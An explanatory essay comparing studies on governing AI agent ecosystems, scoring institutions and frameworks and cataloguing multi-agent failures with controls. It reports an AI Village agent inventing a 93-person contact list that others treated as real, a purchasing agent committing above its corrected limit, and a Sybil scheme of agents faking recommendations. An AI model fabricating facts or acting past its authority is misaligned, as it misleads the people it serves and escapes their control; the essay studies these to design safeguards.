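|---|---|---|
| Adaptation | Allocating capital (1), checking the quality of skills (2), encouraging innovation (1), keeping commitments to shared standards (1) | 5 |
| Goal attainment | Funding governance (0), carrying out policy (2), making binding collective decisions (1), a constitution (0) | 3 |
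| Integration | Hearing competing interests (0), membership and enforcement (2), courts and appeals (0), standards for identity (1) | 3 |
| Latency | Certifying that skills are trustworthy (0), inducting new agents (0), moral norms (1), ultimate values (0) | 1 |

Each score is the number of "yes" answers to four questions: whether the institution has the infrastructure it needs, whether it has a working mechanism, whether it coordinates with the other institutions, and whether written values or principles guide it. A "yes" requires a published specification or dedicated infrastructure, documented use, and a purpose specific to governance. For example, ClawHub's scans for malicious skills count, but discussions on Reddit don't count as a legislature.

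OpenClaw received 12 "yes" answers out of 64 (19%), nine for infrastructure and three for working mechanisms. No institution coordinated with another or was based on written values.

Ruan's 19% is better read as the main estimate within a range of 17% to 30% than as a maximum, although Ruan describes it as "at most 19%". Stricter scoring gives 11 answers (17%) and more generous scoring gives 19 (30%). The paper also calls its score a lower bound, because it would miss undocumented arrangements. Latency comes last however strictly Ruan scores it, so the pattern is more reliable than the percentage.

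Two researchers scored the 64 questions independently and largely agreed, with a Cohen's kappa of 0.82 (1 would be perfect agreement). This suggests that they understood the questions the same way, but it does not show that these are the right questions. The percentage gives every answer equal weight, so a mechanism that blocks malicious skills counts the same as a forum where moral norms might develop, and an ecosystem could double its score without becoming noticeably safer.

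### What five frameworks share and omit

Ruan also compared five frameworks against the 16 cells. The Council of Europe's Framework Convention on AI, a treaty that opened for signature in 2024, covers 12 cells strongly, and the EU AI Act covers 11. Singapore's framework covers four. NIST's initiative on agent standards and a risk-management profile from the Center for Long-Term Cybersecurity at the University of California, Berkeley, cover three each.

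All five frameworks address quality control through measures such as testing, security and monitoring. Ruan's explanation is that they were written mostly with an identifiable organisation in mind, one that deploys a system and must prevent it from doing harm. None covers the allocation of capital among agents or the induction of new ones. Only the treaty and the EU AI Act provide for courts and appeals, and only for people whose rights are at stake. Together the five cover 14 cells at least partly, but Ruan finds nothing in them that would make the sixteen institutions work together.

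The comparison gives higher scores for breadth, so a high score does not mean that a framework controls agents well. The treaty scores highest, but it places obligations on states, which must then pass their own laws. The EU AI Act scores almost as high but doesn't require anyone to oversee an agent that orders coffee. A retailer mainly needs depth in a few areas, and Singapore's framework gives it much more practical help in deciding what its agent may do, though it covers far fewer cells.

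Whether frameworks lack an induction process for new agents depends partly on how induction is defined. Ruan wants every agent to pass a behavioural test before it enters a shared space. Its model and operator would also be recorded, and its owner would commit to common rules. IMDA's framework already asks deployers for tests and traceable identities, but it can't impose these requirements on an unknown party's agent.

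### Whether agents form a society

Ruan concludes that they don't yet. In Parsons's theory, the parts of a society depend on exchanges of money, power, influence and commitment to values. Ruan looked for 12 such exchanges among OpenClaw's institutions and found none that worked, although three existed in rudimentary form. This fits the other evidence from Moltbook, where sustained cooperation was rare.

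It is then unclear why these agents need a society's institutions. Ruan replies that institutions last longer if people set them up before habits become fixed, and gives the example of ICANN, the body that coordinates internet domain names. ICANN was founded in 1998, when the internet had about 150 million users. The comparison is reasonable for agents' identities, which need similar coordination, but less convincing for values. Parsons could assume that people absorb their society's norms and come to want to follow them. Ruan concedes that the analogy with agents is weakest here and argues that outside enforcement must make up for it. But if outsiders have to enforce the rules anyway, they could choose controls for particular harms without a theory of society.

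The theory can also draw attention away from the people involved. Ruan says that agents affected by Moltbook's data breach had no recourse and no appeals process. But any losses would have fallen on the agents' owners, who could complain to the company or to a regulator. People were also behind the malicious skills on ClawHub, and Ruan points out that the attack cost them nothing. One of the paper's remedies is to require a deposit that participants lose if they break the rules. That might well deter some attackers, and it would work the same way whether or not agents form a society.

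Ruan presents the sixteen institutions as a design aid, not a proven law. The claim that all sixteen are necessary would weaken if, for example, an ecosystem with fewer than eight kept its agents cooperative and aligned with human values. Ruan also warns that building only some of them could make things worse. An ecosystem with enforcement but no appeals could expel an agent's owner by mistake and give them no way to return.

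The paper's most useful prediction is that developers will put more work into wallets and payment systems than into monitoring agents' values or writing a constitution, because wallets and payments earn more money. Ruan finds this imbalance in MCP, A2A, ANP, ERC-8004 and dozens of related products. The prediction is plausible, but many of these products connect to one another, so they are not independent evidence for it.

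### Failures inside one organisation

Reid and colleagues at the Gradient Institute, an Australian research organisation, wrote their study for the country's Department of Industry, Science and Resources. For each kind of failure, they list conditions that make it more likely, controls that might prevent or limit it, and who could apply them. They organise the list by their three tiers (singular governance, federated governance and open environments) and don't give scores.

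Even under singular governance, where one organisation can change any part of the system, failures can spread from agent to agent. In mid-2025, several agents were organising an event in the AI Village, a public experiment by the non-profit Sage. An agent running OpenAI's o3 model invented a contact list of 93 people. Another agent, asked to look it up, created an empty file with the list's name. Other agents took the file as proof that the list existed. Four agents searched for the list for four days, although people repeatedly told them it did not exist.

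The organisation could have labelled each shared file with its author and source, which would have made an empty file easier to recognise. It could also have had the agents regularly check important facts against an outside source. The AI Village already used models from different companies, which is another common suggestion, and the error still spread.

Some problems remain even with full control. Testing agents together is difficult because the number of possible situations grows quickly with the number of agents, and the same starting point can lead to different results. Risk assessors usually approve a defined list of activities, but nobody can write such a list for a general-purpose agent. Companies rarely publish the failures they catch internally, so others can't learn from them. Overseers depend on reading agents' reasoning, which further training could make less readable.

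### Failures between organisations with shared rules

Under federated governance, a company depends partly on the shared agreement or platform to remedy mistakes. In an example from Reid and colleagues, a company authorises its purchasing agent to spend up to $20,000 on server hardware. During several days of negotiation, a manager realises the limit should have been $10,000 and corrects it. But the agent checked its authority only at the start, so it agrees to a price above the new limit. The company can't cancel the deal by itself and has to use the marketplace's dispute process.

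The company could prevent this by having its software check the agent's authority again just before any commitment, or by requiring a person to approve large purchases. The marketplace could make both agents confirm the terms in a structured form, and could also impose a cooling-off period during which either principal could cancel.

A cooling-off period would have helped with the coffee orders, because the retailer's manager could have cancelled the third one in the morning. Unlike a spending limit, it also works for mistakes that nobody foresaw. But the supplier must either wait until morning to pack an order, which rules out overnight delivery, or pack it sooner and risk doing the work for nothing.

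Most shared agreements can't yet solve two problems. First, suppliers of agents may adopt incompatible standards, which would prevent firms in the same marketplace from using the same identity system. Second, companies lack places to test their agents against one another's. A retailer can imitate its supplier's agent for testing, but the real one may bargain quite differently because it serves the supplier's interests.

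### Failures in open environments

In an open environment, a deployer controls only its own agents and has two main choices. It can give them a narrow job and treat every counterparty as a possible attacker, or it can adopt voluntary standards and trust only agents that verifiably follow them. The second option requires shared services that largely don't exist yet.

In a Sybil attack, one party poses as many. For example, an agent could register four identities and use three of them to praise the fourth. A retailer's agent looking for a coffee supplier would then find three apparently independent recommendations. The retailer can limit how much it spends with any new supplier. An identity service could do more by tying every agent to a verified principal, so that a reputation system could ignore praise arranged by an agent's owner. The service would need to stop one person from registering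 as several principals, and such checks are hard to do at scale.

Nobody yet runs an identity service that most agents could rely on. Reid and colleagues find no organisation with both the standing and the funding to do for agents what Let's Encrypt did for websites. Credentials are also hard to withdraw, because without a central service there is no reliable way to tell everyone that one is no longer valid. Existing systems instead make credentials expire quickly, which works poorly for long-running agents.

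Emergencies would be even harder to handle, because no single operator could stop a malicious tool that had spread through several registries. An operator that tried might not have legal protection if it interrupted other people's business.

### How few companies connect their agents

Some of these controls are mostly not needed yet. Reid and colleagues had not yet seen an organisation deliberately use explicit protocols to connect different agents across several business functions. A company might have one agent in purchasing and another in customer service, but the two would not normally pass work to each other. The main exception was software development, where a coding agent often starts helper agents for parts of a job. Agents can also affect each other by accident when they edit the same document or calendar.

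The observation comes from a small sample, but it helps in weighing all three studies. Companies that have not connected purchasing to customer service are unlikely to need a voting protocol soon. Much of the evidence for failures between organisations comes from simulations and security tests, and Reid and colleagues acknowledge that nobody has yet observed agents reshaping their own infrastructure at scale.

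Organisations may need to prepare for outside agents before they choose to deal with them. Reid and colleagues say that an organisation enters a more open tier by choosing to operate there, but their own warning about customer service suggests that this can happen without a choice. A company may build a service agent for human customers and assume that it controls every agent involved. If a customer then sends their own agent, the company is dealing with a system it doesn't fully control.

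### How the yardstick shapes the answer

The studies agree that agents lack a dependable way to establish who may take part in a shared system, and that organisations lack a trustworthy common record of what happened. This agreement is useful because the studies have such different starting points, although Kang and Diponegoro had read Ruan's paper and present their own as a complement to it.

The three studies differ on voting. Kang and Diponegoro consider governance incomplete without it. Ruan includes binding collective decisions but would first build a constitution, membership rules and ways to preserve values. Reid and colleagues discuss votes among agents mainly as a source of false agreement.

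These differences follow largely from what each study measures. Kang and Diponegoro look for committee procedures in specifications that were meant to carry messages, so a protocol can score zero for voting even if agents could use it to hold a vote. Ruan starts with a list of institutions, so the study treats even Moltbook's misconfigured database as a missing institution. Reid and colleagues' tiers are more practical because they separate what a company can do alone from what it can't. But the tiers describe which rules the parties share, not how well anyone enforces them, so two firms with a careful contract would be in the same tier as two firms with a contract that nobody reads.

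A protocol that scored 12 out of 12 would still let the third coffee order through, unless someone had made the week's total a condition for escalation. An ecosystem with all sixteen institutions might have excellent courts for disputing the order afterwards, but it would block the order only if one of those institutions enforced the retailer's budget. Reid and colleagues list a control that would work, a hard cap on cumulative spending or resource use, which can apply to a whole group of agents. They recommend such caps mainly for open environments, but the retailer needs one even if it buys all its coffee from a long-standing supplier.
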